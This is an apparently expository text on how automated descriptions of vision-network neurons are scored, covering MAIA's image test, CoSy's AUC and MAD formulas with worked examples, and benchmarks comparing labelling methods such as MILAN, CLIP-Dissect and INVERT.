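They also ran the image test on the artificial units, and MAIA again did better than MILAN and about as well as the experts. The two kinds of evidence agree, which gives some support to the image test. A more direct check would be to run the test on the true concepts and see whether they score higher than all three sets of descriptions.

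### What generated neutral images change

Suppose a unit's activation is b on an ordinary photograph, rises by g on any generated image because of its synthetic look, and rises by a further c if the image contains the described concept. Comparing generated images of the concept with ordinary photographs gives a difference of (b + g + c) − b = g + c. Comparing them with generated neutral images gives (b + g + c) − (b + g) = c, which removes the effect of the synthetic look.

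It cancels fully only if g is the same for both sets of prompts, and g may differ. "A Venetian mask" will probably produce a close-up of one object against a plain background, while "a field of flowers" produces a wide landscape. A unit that responds to close-ups would then activate more on the mask images, and the description "intricate masks" would score higher because of a difference in framing.

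A larger problem is that the baseline now depends on which prompts GPT-4 labels as neutral. Suppose a unit responds to human faces and a labelling method describes it as "intricate masks". Images of masks would activate the unit much more than images of a red bus or a field of flowers, because most masks have eyes and a mouth, but they would not activate it much more than portraits of people. The second stage of the test makes this worse by picking the prompts that fit the description least. These are the easiest comparisons available, and they can show that a description is related to what the unit responds to, but not that it is precise.

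The shared pool of prompts supplies some harder comparisons, but only by chance. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 on dogs or cars and 1 on anything else, and MILAN describes it as "dogs" and MAIA as "dogs or cars". If the seven neutral images for "dogs" show only things like buses and flowers, the gap for "dogs" is 5 − 1 = 4, the same as for the complete description. If three of the seven show cars, from prompts that GPT-4 wrote for MAIA's description, the neutral average rises to (3 × 5 + 4 × 1) / 7 = 2.7 and the gap falls to 2.3. The incomplete description therefore scores lower only if GPT-4 happens to choose car prompts from among those that all have equally little to do with dogs.

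The pool can also raise the score of a vague description. If a unit responds to dogs and the rival descriptions are "animals" and "dogs", GPT-4 may match "animals" with the prompts for dogs, since they fit it too. The vaguer description then scores almost as high as the exact one. Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the method mainly discriminates between labelling procedures and is informative only if those procedures lead to relevant prompts. If all three descriptions are wrong, the 42 images may not include anything the unit responds to. A description's score therefore depends on the rivals it is tested with, and adding a fourth labelling method could change the scores of the other three.

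### The image generator's part in MAIA's lead

MAIA bases its descriptions partly on how a unit responds to images from Stable Diffusion. If the test images come from the same generator, MAIA has already tested the unit on this kind of image, while MILAN has not. The human experts had the same advantage, which may partly explain why both they and MAIA beat MILAN.

An experiment with different tools gives some idea of what generated images contribute. On the quarter of the units that the experts described, the researchers gave the agent only ImageNet photographs, or image generation with Stable Diffusion 1.5, or image generation with DALL-E 3, a newer model from OpenAI. The gaps between predicted and neutral images were:

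| Network | Photographs only | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1.99 | 2.23 | 3.11 |
| DINO | 1.85 | 2.21 | 2.15 |
| CLIP encoder | 0.44 | 1.87 | 2.44 |

Generated images helped on all three networks, and on the CLIP encoder they accounted for most of the gap. The better generator widened the gap on two networks but not on DINO. Shaham and colleagues suggest that MAIA is limited more by the quality of its tools than by its ability to use them. Stable Diffusion 1.5 often gave a colour or other attribute to the wrong object, and the editing tool failed at unusual changes such as replacing a person with a vase. These errors sometimes led MAIA to a wrong description.

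### Repeating the work with other models

The published scores depend on particular versions of commercial models. GPT-4V ran the experiments, and GPT-4 wrote and sorted the test prompts. A different language model would write different neutral prompts, so anyone scoring a new method this way should also rescore the old ones.

Replacing the agent's model was difficult at first. *Beyond Top Activations* ran MAIA in 2025 with GPT-4o, which was cheaper and better than GPT-4V. Even so, the first run produced no description for about 10 units of ResNet-50 and 20 of the vision transformer, and had to be repeated for those units. Open models worked badly because they failed to write code that ran, accepted only one image at a time, and lost track of the images when the prompt was long.

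OpenMAIA (Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025), an open-source successor to MAIA, also gives a multimodal model tools for finding top-activating images, generating new ones and editing them. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) argues that both agents are complex and hard to interpret. It instead uses a small language model and an image generator in a fixed loop.

*AnyBottle* (2026) keeps the agent but simplifies its task for vision-language models that run locally. It shortens MAIA's instructions to fit a limited context, asks for only one to three prompts or edits per program, and tells the agent to conclude after 25 rounds. This limit saves computation, but the agent then has to describe even units that need more experiments, and the human experts sometimes needed 39 experiments.

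## CoSy: the scoring procedure and its checks

CoSy, short for Concept Synthesis, compares generated images with a fixed set of real photographs, so, unlike in MAIA's test, a description's score doesn't depend on the other descriptions being compared. Anyone can score a new labelling method without rescoring the old ones, as long as the generator, the prompt and the photographs stay the same. Kopf and colleagues presented CoSy at NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference, and released the code.

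### From a description to two sets of activations

CoSy first puts the description into a prompt, such as "realistic photo of a close up of swimming shark", and generates images from it. Kopf and colleagues use 50 images, but the number is adjustable. Their default generator is Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger successor to the version that MAIA uses.

The second step runs these images and a control set of real photographs through the network and records the unit's activation on each. For a channel of a convolutional network, the activation is the mean over the feature map. The control set is the ImageNet validation set for a network trained on ImageNet, and the Places365 validation set for a network trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. The control activations don't depend on the description, so they need to be computed only once per unit.

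In the third step, CoSy uses the two sets of activations to compute two scores, AUC and the mean activation difference (MAD), and reports both.

### The two formulas

Let A₀ be the set of n control activations and A₁ the set of m activations on generated images. AUC compares every control activation a with every generated activation b:

AUC = (number of pairs with a < b) / (n × m)

An AUC of 1 means every generated image activates the unit more than every control photograph does. If the generated images are no different from the control photographs, the AUC is about 0.5.

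MAD compares the averages:

MAD = (mean of A₁ − mean of A₀) / s₀

s₀ = √[ Σ (a − mean of A₀)² / (n − 1) ]

The sum runs over all control activations, so s₀ is their standard deviation. Because the difference is divided by s₀, multiplying all of a unit's activations by ten would leave the score unchanged. A MAD of 2 means that the unit's average activation on the generated images is two control standard deviations above its average on the photographs.

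Suppose a unit's activations are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0 on five control photographs, and 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 on three generated images. Pairing each photograph with each generated image gives 5 × 3 = 15 pairs. The activation of 0.9 is higher than four of the five control activations, and the other two are higher than all five, so the AUC is 14/15, or about 0.93. The mean activation is 1.067 on the generated images and 0.4 on the photographs, a difference of 0.667. The squared deviations of the control activations add up to 0.5, so s₀ = √(0.5/4) ≈ 0.354, and the MAD is 0.667/0.354, or about 1.89.

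Small changes to these numbers affect the two scores differently:

| Change to the example | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.93 | 1.89 |
| The highest generated activation is 12 instead of 1.2 | 0.93 | 12.07 |
| The generated activations are 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| The highest control activation is 10 instead of 1.0 | 0.80 | −0.26 |

In the second row, one extreme image multiplies the MAD by more than six, while the AUC stays the same because that image already had a higher activation than every photograph. In the third row, the AUC rises to a perfect score because every generated image now has a higher activation than every photograph, but the MAD falls because the generated images' average activation is slightly lower. In the last row, one extreme photograph makes the MAD negative, even though the generated images still have the higher activation in 80% of the comparisons.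 With 50,000 photographs, a single one has much less influence, but a unit with very large activations on a small share of them still has a large s₀ and therefore a lower MAD.

AUC is the safer score when a few images are strange, for example because they don't match the description. MAD is more useful once AUC is close to its maximum. If two descriptions both have an AUC of 1, only MAD can show that the images from one activate the unit far more strongly.

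In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, a paper about a newer labelling method, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) keep CoSy's AUC but replace MAD with a ratio: the unit's mean activation on generated images divided by its highest activation on any photograph in the collection. The ratio is easy to interpret because a value near 1 means that the generated images activate the unit about as strongly as its best photograph. But it would also be high for a unit that activates strongly on almost everything, which is why Bouanani and colleagues include AUC. MAD is less prone to this problem because it subtracts the control mean.

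Ties also affect the AUC for units that are often exactly zero. CoSy's printed formula counts only pairs with a < b, so a tie counts as a loss for the generated image. The usual definition, which Oikarinen and colleagues use, counts a tie as half a win. If a sparse autoencoder feature is zero on 99% of control photographs and active on 40% of the generated images, its AUC is about 0.70 under the usual definition but only about 0.40 under the printed formula. The second score looks worse than chance, even though the description is clearly related to the feature. Common statistical software counts ties as half, so anyone comparing published AUCs for sparse features should check which rule the code applies. The output neurons in CoSy's own checks almost never tie, so those results don't depend on the rule.

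### Control photographs that show the concept

CoSy treats all control photographs as counterexamples, but some may show the described concept, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out. This hardly matters for a single ImageNet class, which makes up only 0.1% of the validation photographs, but it matters more for concepts that appear in many photographs.

The size of the effect is easy to work out for an ideal unit that gives 1 whenever the concept is present and 0 otherwise. Suppose the description is exactly right, the generator draws it perfectly, and a share p of the control photographs show the concept. The control mean is then p and the control standard deviation is about √(p(1 − p)), which gives

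MAD = (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

The AUC is 1 − p/2 if ties count as half. For four values of p, the scores of this perfect description are:

| Share of control photographs showing the concept | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (one ImageNet class) | 0.9995 | 31.6 |
| 1% | 0.995 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 3.0 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 1.2 |

Real units are noisier, so their scores are lower, but the pattern remains. A perfect description of a common thing and a mediocre description of a rare one could both have a MAD of 3. MAD is therefore best for comparing descriptions of the same unit. Units that respond to rare things can dominate an average of MAD over many units. AUC is much less sensitive to rarity, although a correct description of something common still can't reach 1.

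A few unrecognised examples of the concept barely change these scores. Oikarinen and colleagues consider this an advantage, but it also lets descriptions that are too narrow score well.

### Choosing a prompt and a generator

Generated images are useful for this test only if they resemble real examples of the concept. To choose a prompt and a generator, Kopf and colleagues took 50 random ImageNet classes and made 50 images of each with five prompts and two freely available models, SDXL and Stable Cascade. They then used CLIP to measure how similar the generated images were to real photographs of the same class. They repeated the comparison with 50 categories from Places365. The average cosine similarities, where higher is better, were:

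| Prompt | ImageNet, SDXL | ImageNet, Stable Cascade | Places365, SDXL | Places365, Stable Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a [concept]" | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| "a painting of [concept]" | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| "photo of [concept]" | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| "realistic photo of [concept]" | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]" | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

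The painting prompt, which the researchers included as a deliberately poor choice, came last everywhere. On ImageNet, the close-up prompt with SDXL came first and became CoSy's default. On Places365, "photo of" did best. These results fit the datasets, since most ImageNet photographs show one main object, as a close-up does. A Places365 scene such as a kitchen is recognisable by its layout, and a close-up might show only a tap or a pan.

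The differences between prompts are tiny, except for the painting prompt. The close-up prompt scores 0.01 higher than "photo of" on ImageNet and 0.01 lower on Places365, while the similarities have a standard deviation of 0.08 or 0.09. Euclidean distance is slightly better for "photo of" on ImageNet (7.94 against 7.97, where lower is better). LPIPS, a measure designed to match human judgments of similarity, is 0.72 for both prompts. The evidence supports asking for a photograph, but is too weak to show that one wording of that request is better than another.

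The paper is also inconsistent about the Places365 prompt. The comparison favours "photo of", but the main benchmark of labelling methods reportedly uses the fourth prompt, "realistic photo of", for networks trained on Places365. With SDXL, that prompt scored 0.62, slightly below even the close-up prompt. This may be a numbering mistake. If not, the benchmark used a slightly worse prompt, though a difference of 0.02 would probably not change much.

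The similarity of 0.72 is hard to judge because the paper gives no corresponding figure for two real photographs of the same class. Two photographs of coffee mugs can differ a lot in lighting, background and angle. If pairs of real photographs also average around 0.72, the generated images are as similar to real photographs as those are to each other, whereas an average of 0.85 would mean that the generated images lack something real photographs share.

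Kopf and colleagues also compared the generated images with each other. They regard very high similarity as a defect, since real examples of a concept vary. The default close-up prompt looks worse than "photo of" on this measure, with an average similarity of 0.89 rather than 0.84 between two SDXL images of the same ImageNet class. Stable Cascade's images were even more alike, at 0.94 and 0.92. Fifty nearly identical pictures provide less evidence than fifty varied ones. If all the mugs are white and stand on a wooden table, the test can't show whether the unit responds to mugs, white crockery or wood.

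The lack of variety may be worst for general descriptions. In a small experiment, the researchers started from "ladybug" and "pug" and generated images for increasingly general terms, ending with "entity". They expected images of broader concepts to vary more, but found no such pattern. They suspect that the generator's settings affect variety more than the breadth of the prompt does. Two starting points are too few to settle the question, but the result is a concern for CoSy. Images for "animal" should vary much more than images for "pug". If they don't, CoSy tests a broad description on only a few of the things it covers, and the score depends on which ones the generator happens to produce.

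A single prompt for all descriptions also suits some better than others. For a unit described as "striped", CoSy would use the odd prompt "Realistic photo of a close up of striped". Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, use one prompt for objects, which specifies their natural setting, and another for textures, which specifies a close-up in which the texture fills the frame. CoSy does almost the reverse for ImageNet objects, using a close-up prompt. It could adopt separate prompts too, but someone would have to classify each description as an object or a texture, and different classifications could give different scores.

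### Real and generated images of the same class

Images with similar CLIP embeddings could still affect another network differently. Kopf and colleagues therefore compared responses to real and generated images in four networks trained on ImageNet: ResNet-18, DenseNet-161, GoogLeNet and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They took the output neurons for 50 random classes in each network, generated 50 images from each class name, and calculated the MAD between each neuron's activations on these images and on real photographs of its class. A MAD of zero would mean no average difference.

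In all four networks, the median was slightly above zero, so the generated images activated the neurons a little more than the real ones did. For the "coffee mug" neuron of ResNet-18, the two sets of activations overlapped heavily. The researchers conclude that the networks respond similarly to both kinds of image. They call the difference small because zero lies within one standard deviation of the values for the 50 classes. That only shows that the classes vary widely, and the average difference could still be above zero. The shift is probably real, though modest, because it has the same direction in all four networks. This may be because a prompt for a close-up produces a large, unobstructed object, while many ImageNet photographs show the object small or partly hidden.

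This check matters because CoSy's control photographs are real, so any response to the synthetic look of the generated images stays in the score. MAIA's neutral images are also generated, so there the response mostly cancels out. The result for output neurons suggests that they respond little to the synthetic look. But training pushes an output neuron to respond to its class in every style of picture and to ignore everything else. Hidden units have no such training target, and some may respond to the smooth surfaces or fine textures that distinguish a generated image from a photograph.

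In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) found a difference in the opposite direction when they tested hidden neurons. They trained the convolutional network InceptionV3 to recognise scenes and studied the 64 neurons in its last hidden layer. They gave the neurons descriptions such as "snowy mountain" and "cars", and confirmed 24 of the descriptions with photographs from the web. For each test photograph, they then had SDXL generate a counterpart from the name of the scene and a list of the objects in it.

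When a neuron's described concept appeared among the objects in a real photograph, the photograph activated the neuron more than its generated counterpart in 66% of 890 comparisons. The average difference was 0.74, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.87. The analysis excluded pairs in which either the photograph or the generated image produced zero activation.

Sen Sarma and colleagues also report a much more striking figure of 96% for neurons they selected because they had reached at least 80% of their highest activation on the real photograph. This is little evidence about generated images, because almost any other picture would activate those neurons less, including another real photograph of the same kind of scene.

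Part of the 66% could also be due to SDXL leaving out objects or drawing them small when the prompt lists many. To preserve the content better, the researchers also had Stable Diffusion 1.5 make moderate changes to each real photograph while keeping its layout. The real version then activated the relevant neurons more in 74% of comparisons, so missing objects probably don't explain the whole effect. The percentage may have risen because Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a weaker generator. The researchers also tested blur and JPEG compression, and conclude that loss of image quality alone does not account for the differences.

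If this result holds for other networks, CoSy underrates good descriptions of some hidden units. The effect depends on the unit. The "snowy mountain" neuron had a median activation of 7.05 on web photographs of its concept and 0.25 on other photographs, so a drop of 0.74 would barely affect its score. For the "cars" neuron, the medians were 1.40 and 0, so the same drop would remove about half the difference. Comparisons between labelling methods would be affected less, because the same generator makes both methods' images, unless one method's descriptions are harder to draw realistically.

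Astolfi and colleagues also compared the directions that real and generated images of 41 concepts define in the last two convolutional layers of four classifiers. The concepts included textures and materials as well as objects, and the team used three newer generators, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. They conclude that using such synthetic images to analyse networks still raises open questions. Hidden layers therefore still need to be checked separately, even with a better generator.

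### True labels against random ones

The central check is whether CoSy gives high scores to correct descriptions and low scores to wrong ones. For output neurons, the class name is the correct description. Kopf and colleagues compared its score with that of a randomly chosen class name in the same four networks. The average AUC was 0.98 to 0.99 for the true labels and 0.44 to 0.49 for the random labels.

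They then repeated the experiment with the target class excluded:

| Network | AUC, true label | AUC, random label | MAD, true label | MAD, random label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.98 ± 0.09 | 0.52 ± 0.24 | 6.59 ± 2.14 | 0.08 ± 0.91 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.99 ± 0.08 | 0.52 ± 0.24 | 7.33 ± 1.91 | 0.04 ± 0.84 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 ± 0.07 | 0.49 ± 0.24 | 8.01 ± 2.28 | −0.01 ± 0.81 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 ± 0.05 | 0.52 ± 0.22 | 14.7 ± 3.88 | 0.13 ± 1.11 |

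The figures after ± are standard deviations. According to the paper's text, the researchers removed photographs of the target class from the control set in the repeat, but according to the table's caption, they removed the target class from the random labels.

The numbers fit the text better. In the first run, the true labels had a MAD of 6.46 on ResNet-18. The target class makes up 0.1% of the control photographs, and its activations lie about 6.5 standard deviations above the mean, so it contributes about 0.001 × 6.5² = 0.042, or 4%, of the control variance. Removing it would reduce the standard deviation by about 2% and raise the MAD to about 6.6. The MAD in the repeat was 6.59. For DenseNet-161, the same calculation gives a rise from 7.11 to about 7.3, and the MAD in the repeat was 7.33. Excluding the target class only from the random labels wouldn't have changed the true labels' scores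 unless the researchers also drew new neurons. On either reading, the exclusion makes little difference.

The gap between true and random labels is very large, so the procedure works for descriptions of this kind. It shows that SDXL can draw most ImageNet classes well enough for four different networks to recognise them, and that the formulas detect the response. But the true labels' AUCs have standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.09, which is a lot for averages so close to 1, so a few correct labels must have scored far below the rest. Ambiguous names are one possible cause. ImageNet has separate classes for the bird and the machine called "crane", and a prompt containing only that word can't match both.

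The random labels have an average AUC of about 0.5, but their standard deviation of about 0.24 matters more for interpreting a single score. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, one random label in six has an AUC above about 0.75. Most of this spread reflects real differences in how a neuron responds to unrelated classes. A neuron for one breed of dog, for instance, probably responds more to cats than to a typical photograph, and less to lorries. Chance in the generated images explains little of the spread, since the AUC would have a standard error of only about 0.04 if 50 generated images were like 50 random control photographs.

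Testing whether a description's AUC differs significantly from 0.5 is therefore not very informative. With 50 images, an AUC of 0.65 would be more than three standard errors above chance, but many random labels score at least as high. The scores of random labels for the same unit would be a better baseline. An experimenter could generate images for a few hundred arbitrary words once, reuse them for every unit, and count how many of the words score higher than the description.

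MAD separated the two groups more clearly. The random labels' scores had a standard deviation of about 1, while the true labels' scores averaged at least 6.59. But MAD is a poor basis for comparing networks. ViT-B/16's true labels have about twice the MAD of ResNet-18's, although the labels are equally correct and the AUCs are almost the same, because the transformer's output neurons respond to their own class by a larger margin.

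### Ten seeds and the computing cost

CoSy's score varies slightly with the seed, the number that fixes the starting noise, because each seed produces different images. To measure this variation, Kopf and colleagues scored the true labels of six ResNet-18 output neurons with ten seeds each. The labels were bulbul (a songbird), china cabinet, leatherback turtle, beer bottle, half track (a military vehicle) and hard disc. The mean AUC was 0.9984, and the average standard deviation across seeds was 0.0007. Beer bottle, whose generated images differed most from each other, had the lowest AUC (0.9919) and the largest standard deviation (0.0038).

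The scores are this stable partly because the test used only correct labels. An AUC can't exceed 1, so scores this close to the maximum have almost no room to vary. Scores would vary more for a description whose images only sometimes activate the unit. If half of the images activated the unit more than every control photograph and the other half activated it less than every control photograph, the AUC would average 0.5, and its standard error with 50 images would be 0.5/√50, or about 0.07. That is an extreme case, with a hundred times the variation in the seed test. For a single unit, a difference of a few hundredths between two middling descriptions could easily reverse with another seed. Averages over many units are more stable because such errors partly cancel out.

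Generating the images takes most of the time. On three Tesla V100S graphics cards, Kopf and colleagues needed about 12 minutes to make 50 images for each of three prompts, or about four minutes per description. At that rate, testing three labelling methods on 50 units would take about ten hours if all 150 descriptions were different, and testing one description for each of the 2,048 channels in ResNet-50's last block would take almost six days. Describe-and-Dissect, with its smaller image generator, takes less than 40 seconds per unit on one similar card.

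Experimenters can save some of this time by reusing images when two methods give the same description, or when the same word describes units in several networks. This is especially useful for methods such as CLIP-Dissect that choose from a fixed list of words. Free-form descriptions rarely repeat exactly, so they need new images almost every time.

### Nearly right descriptions and hidden units

Kopf and colleagues conclude from their checks that CoSy "guarantees a reliable explanation evaluation". That is too strong, because random class names are easy to reject. Labelling methods are more likely to give a dog unit the name of the wrong breed, or of something that often appears next to a dog, and they rarely make a mistake as obvious as "hard disc".

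A wrong label can score well if it is close to the correct one. Suppose an output neuron responds most to Siberian huskies, less but about equally to all other dogs, and least to everything else. About 12% of ImageNet's photographs show dogs. Generated images of beagles would activate the neuron more than the 88% of photographs that show other things and about half of those that show dogs. The wrong label "beagle" would therefore have an AUC of 0.88 + 0.06 = 0.94, compared with almost 1 for the correct label.

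An AUC of 0.94 looks suspicious for an output neuron because true labels usually score higher, but hidden units have no true labels for comparison. If a hidden unit responds equally to all dogs, "dog" is a perfect description, and its AUC is also 1 − 0.12/2 = 0.94. The same score can therefore come from the wrong breed for one unit and an exact description for another. A check that replaced the random class with the most similar one would have shown how often CoSy still prefers the true label, and by how much.

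The checks also cover only named classes. Class names are mostly ordinary nouns, which are common in the captions that text-to-image models learn from, but units in early layers often respond to edges, colours or simple patterns. Kopf and colleagues show several such units from layer 2 of ResNet-18, for which the labelling methods mostly proposed complex things rather than the simple patterns the units seemed to detect. Those descriptions should score low. But the paper doesn't test whether a correct description, such as one naming an edge at a particular angle, would score higher. It might not, because SDXL may be unable to draw the edge without adding an object. A low average score in an early layer could therefore come from poor descriptions, poor images or both.

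Testing CoSy on artificial units like those in MAIA's tests could separate these causes. CoSy could score each unit's exact description alongside slightly wrong versions. For early layers, a hand-made filter that detects stripes at one angle could serve the same purpose. If "diagonal stripes" scored poorly for that filter, the problem would be the generated images.

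## CoSy's ranking of labelling methods

Kopf and colleagues used CoSy to compare three labelling methods. INVERT and CLIP-Dissect scored well on most networks, while MILAN scored little better than random labels. The gap between MILAN and the other two is much too large to be due to chance, though some of it probably comes from descriptions that an image generator can't draw. The ranking of INVERT relative to CLIP-Dissect is much less certain.

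### The benchmark on six networks

Of the six networks, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and DINO were trained on ImageNet, while DenseNet-161 and a second ResNet-50 were trained on Places365. Kopf and colleagues randomly chose 50 units from the second-to-last layer of each network. The labelling methods used 50,000 training photographs, none of which were in CoSy's control set. The figures after ± are standard deviations over the 50 units.

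| Network | AUC, MILAN | AUC, CLIP-Dissect | AUC, INVERT | MAD, MILAN | MAD, CLIP-Dissect | MAD, INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 0.61 ± 0.23 | 0.93 ± 0.11 | 0.93 ± 0.11 | 0.69 ± 1.35 | 3.85 ± 1.88 | 3.23 ± 1.72 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.44 ± 0.23 | 0.95 ± 0.08 | 0.96 ± 0.06 | −0.08 ± 0.72 | 4.98 ± 2.57 | 4.62 ± 2.26 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.53 ± 0.19 | 0.78 ± 0.19 | 0.89 ± 0.17 | 0.12 ± 0.76 | 1.29 ± 1.01 | 1.67 ± 0.82 |
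| DINO (ImageNet) | 0.59 ± 0.21 | 0.95 ± 0.08 | 0.73 ± 0.27 | 0.37 ± 0.91 | 4.59 ± 2.62 | 2.70 ± 3.48 |
| DenseNet-161 (Places365) | 0.56 ± 0.28 | 0.82 ± 0.21 | 0.85 ± 0.16 | 0.44 ± 1.30 | 2.52 ± 2.33 | 2.21 ± 1.95 |
| ResNet-50 (Places365) | 0.65 ± 0.28 | 0.92 ± 0.11 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 1.11 ± 1.67 | 3.73 ± 2.39 | 3.54 ± 1.99 |

Of the six networks, INVERT has the highest AUC on four and ties on a fifth, while CLIP-Dissect has the highest MAD on five. Three of INVERT's four AUC wins are by 0.03 or less and its one loss is by 0.22, so counting wins makes it look better on AUC than it is. CLIP-Dissect's average AUC is 0.89, and INVERT's is 0.88.

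With 50 units per network, most of these differences are small enough to be noise. INVERT's lead on ViT-B/16 is about three standard errors, and CLIP-Dissect's lead on DINO is more than five. On the other four networks, the AUCs differ by about one standard error or less. This calculation treats the two methods' scores as independent. If both methods described the same units, a unit-by-unit comparison would be more precise, but the paper doesn't report one. The LINE paper scored these methods with CoSy again in 2026.

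On DINO, the standard deviation of INVERT's MAD is larger than the mean, so INVERT's labels probably fitted some units very well and others hardly at all. DINO was trained without class labels, so its units may match ImageNet's categories less closely, and CLIP-Dissect had thousands of other words to choose from. That would explain the result, but the benchmark doesn't test this explanation.

MILAN's average AUC ranges from 0.44 to 0.65. Random class names averaged between 0.44 and 0.52 in CoSy's checks on output neurons, with a similar spread. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, images made from MILAN's descriptions activated the units slightly less than ordinary photographs did. The large spread on the Places365 ResNet-50 suggests that some descriptions were good, even though the average was poor.

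### INVERT optimises the score that CoSy reports

INVERT chooses the label with the highest AUC, and CoSy then scores that label by AUC. Both use the same formula, but INVERT compares photographs that have the label with photographs that don't, while CoSy compares generated images with control photographs. If generated images of a class affect a unit much as real ones do, CoSy measures again what INVERT has already maximised. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the AUC results towards INVERT. Three of them, including Kopf and Bykov, also helped develop INVERT.

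INVERT's high AUC shows that labels chosen on training photographs also work on generated images. But it doesn't show that INVERT's way of choosing labels is better, because a rival method limited to the same labels could beat INVERT only through chance or differences between real and generated images.

MAD is a partial check, since INVERT doesn't optimise it. CLIP-Dissect scores best on MAD on all four convolutional networks, but by small margins. This may be because it picks a word that matches a unit's 100 top-activating images, which favours things that activate the unit strongly. INVERT rates a label just as highly when its photographs activate the unit only slightly more than other photographs do, as long as they do so consistently.

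The benchmark also limited INVERT to one concept per description. The full method can combine several, which should help with units that respond to more than one thing. *Beyond Top Activations* tested INVERT with one concept and with three, using the CLIP-like model SigLIP to estimate which photographs fit a description. Allowing three concepts instead of one raised the average correlation with the units' activations from 0.187 to 0.234 on ResNet-50, but lowered it from 0.134 to 0.110 on ViT-B/16. The limit therefore probably hurt INVERT on some networks and not on others.

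Without the restriction in CoSy, an image generator given the prompt "trailer truck OR garbage truck" might draw both trucks in one picture, or always draw the same one. An experimenter would have to generate images for each part of the prompt separately and decide how to combine them.

### Class names and vague phrases

INVERT can use only the labels of its dataset. CLIP-Dissect chose from a list of the 20,000 most common English words, to which Kopf and colleagues added the dataset's class names. Both methods could therefore label a neuron with an exact class name, such as "leatherback turtle". MILAN writes phrases in the style of the human descriptions it was trained on, rather than choosing from a list.

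Class names have several advantages in this test. The units come from the layer just before the output, which the network uses to separate these same classes. The names are mostly concrete nouns, which SDXL can draw, and the researchers chose SDXL and the default prompt because the results resembled photographs of ImageNet classes. The benchmark therefore compares vocabularies as well as methods. Running CLIP-Dissect without the added class names would have shown how much they contribute.

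Adding the class names is sensible when labelling a late layer of an ImageNet classifier, and the benchmark shows how well the methods work in that setting. It gives less evidence of how well they would work on a network whose training categories are unknown or too coarse to describe its units.

MILAN often produced descriptions such as "white areas", "nothing" and "similar patterns". Kopf and colleagues say that the difficulty of generating images from these probably contributed significantly to its low scores. They add that the difficulty also reflects poorly on the descriptions, because people should be able to understand a description in any case.

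The reply holds for "nothing" and "similar patterns", which would not help anyone predict a unit's activations, but not for "white areas", which a person can easily understand and look for in a photograph. Even if a unit responds to white areas, CoSy could give this description a low score. SDXL has to turn the phrase into a picture of something, perhaps a wall or a plate, and the unit may respond differently to that. Many control photographs also contain white areas, which would lower the AUC further.

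The paper doesn't report how many of MILAN's descriptions were this vague, or how the more concrete ones scored. MILAN's being designed for convolutional networks explains little of its poor performance, since its average AUC is about 0.56 on the two transformers and 0.57 on the four convolutional networks.

### Scores by layer, with FALCON added

In a second experiment, Kopf and colleagues tested 50 random units from each of ResNet-18's four main blocks and 50 from its output layer. They added FALCON to the comparison, but could apply it only to blocks 2 to 4. Scores were generally higher in later layers, more clearly for MAD than for AUC. INVERT and CLIP-Dissect scored well throughout, while MILAN and FALCON had AUCs near 0.5.

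FALCON normally describes only units that have more than ten highly activating images and a CLIP similarity above 0.8. Only 7 of 128 units in layer 2, 5 of 256 in layer 3 and 15 of 512 in layer 4 passed this filter, or about 3% overall. To test FALCON on random units, the researchers set both thresholds to zero. In a random sample of 50 units from one of these layers, only one to three would be expected to pass the original filter, so FALCON's result in the main comparison is almost entirely for units that it would normally leave undescribed.

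The researchers also compared all four methods on the 27 units that passed FALCON's filter. FALCON and MILAN again had lower MADs than the other two. The changed settings therefore don't seem to explain FALCON's poor result, although 5 to 15 units per layer is a small sample. The filter is also a serious limitation in practice, since someone studying a whole layer would get descriptions for very few of its units.

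The fall in early layers is harder to interpret. Kopf and colleagues take it to mean that the descriptions there are worse, which fits their examples of complex descriptions for simple layer 2 units. But INVERT and CLIP-Dissect had high AUCs in these layers, perhaps because images of the things they named contained the patterns the units respond to, as pictures of zebras contain stripes.

MAD could also fall because edges and simple textures occur in most control photographs, which limits the score of even a perfect description. The same MAD can therefore mean a good description in layer 1 and a mediocre one in layer 4, so comparing layers by their average scores is unsafe.

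### A ranking by human raters

In their crowdsourced study, Oikarinen and colleagues also rank labelling methods, but they use raters' judgments of real photographs instead of generated images. A description's score is the correlation between the presence of the described concept and the unit's activation. The first version, from June 2025, used 90 photographs per description and two raters per photograph. The final version, *Beyond Top Activations*, appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026 and used 180 photographs and three raters.

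Having three people label all 50,000 validation photographs for a single description would cost about $600. A random sample of 180 would be cheap but nearly useless for a rare concept. If the concept appears in 0.1% of photographs, such a sample would contain 0.18 examples on average. The researchers therefore favoured photographs that were likely to affect the correlation, using SigLIP to guess where the concept appeared:

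q(x) = 0.8 × s(x) + 0.2 × (1/50,000)

Here q(x) is the probability of drawing photograph x, and s(x) is proportional to the size of the product of the unit's activation and SigLIP's estimate of whether the concept is present, both standardised. The second term gives every photograph some chance of selection. To correct for the uneven sampling, the researchers weighted each photograph by (1/50,000)/q(x) when estimating the correlation, so a photograph ten times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling counted one-tenth as much.

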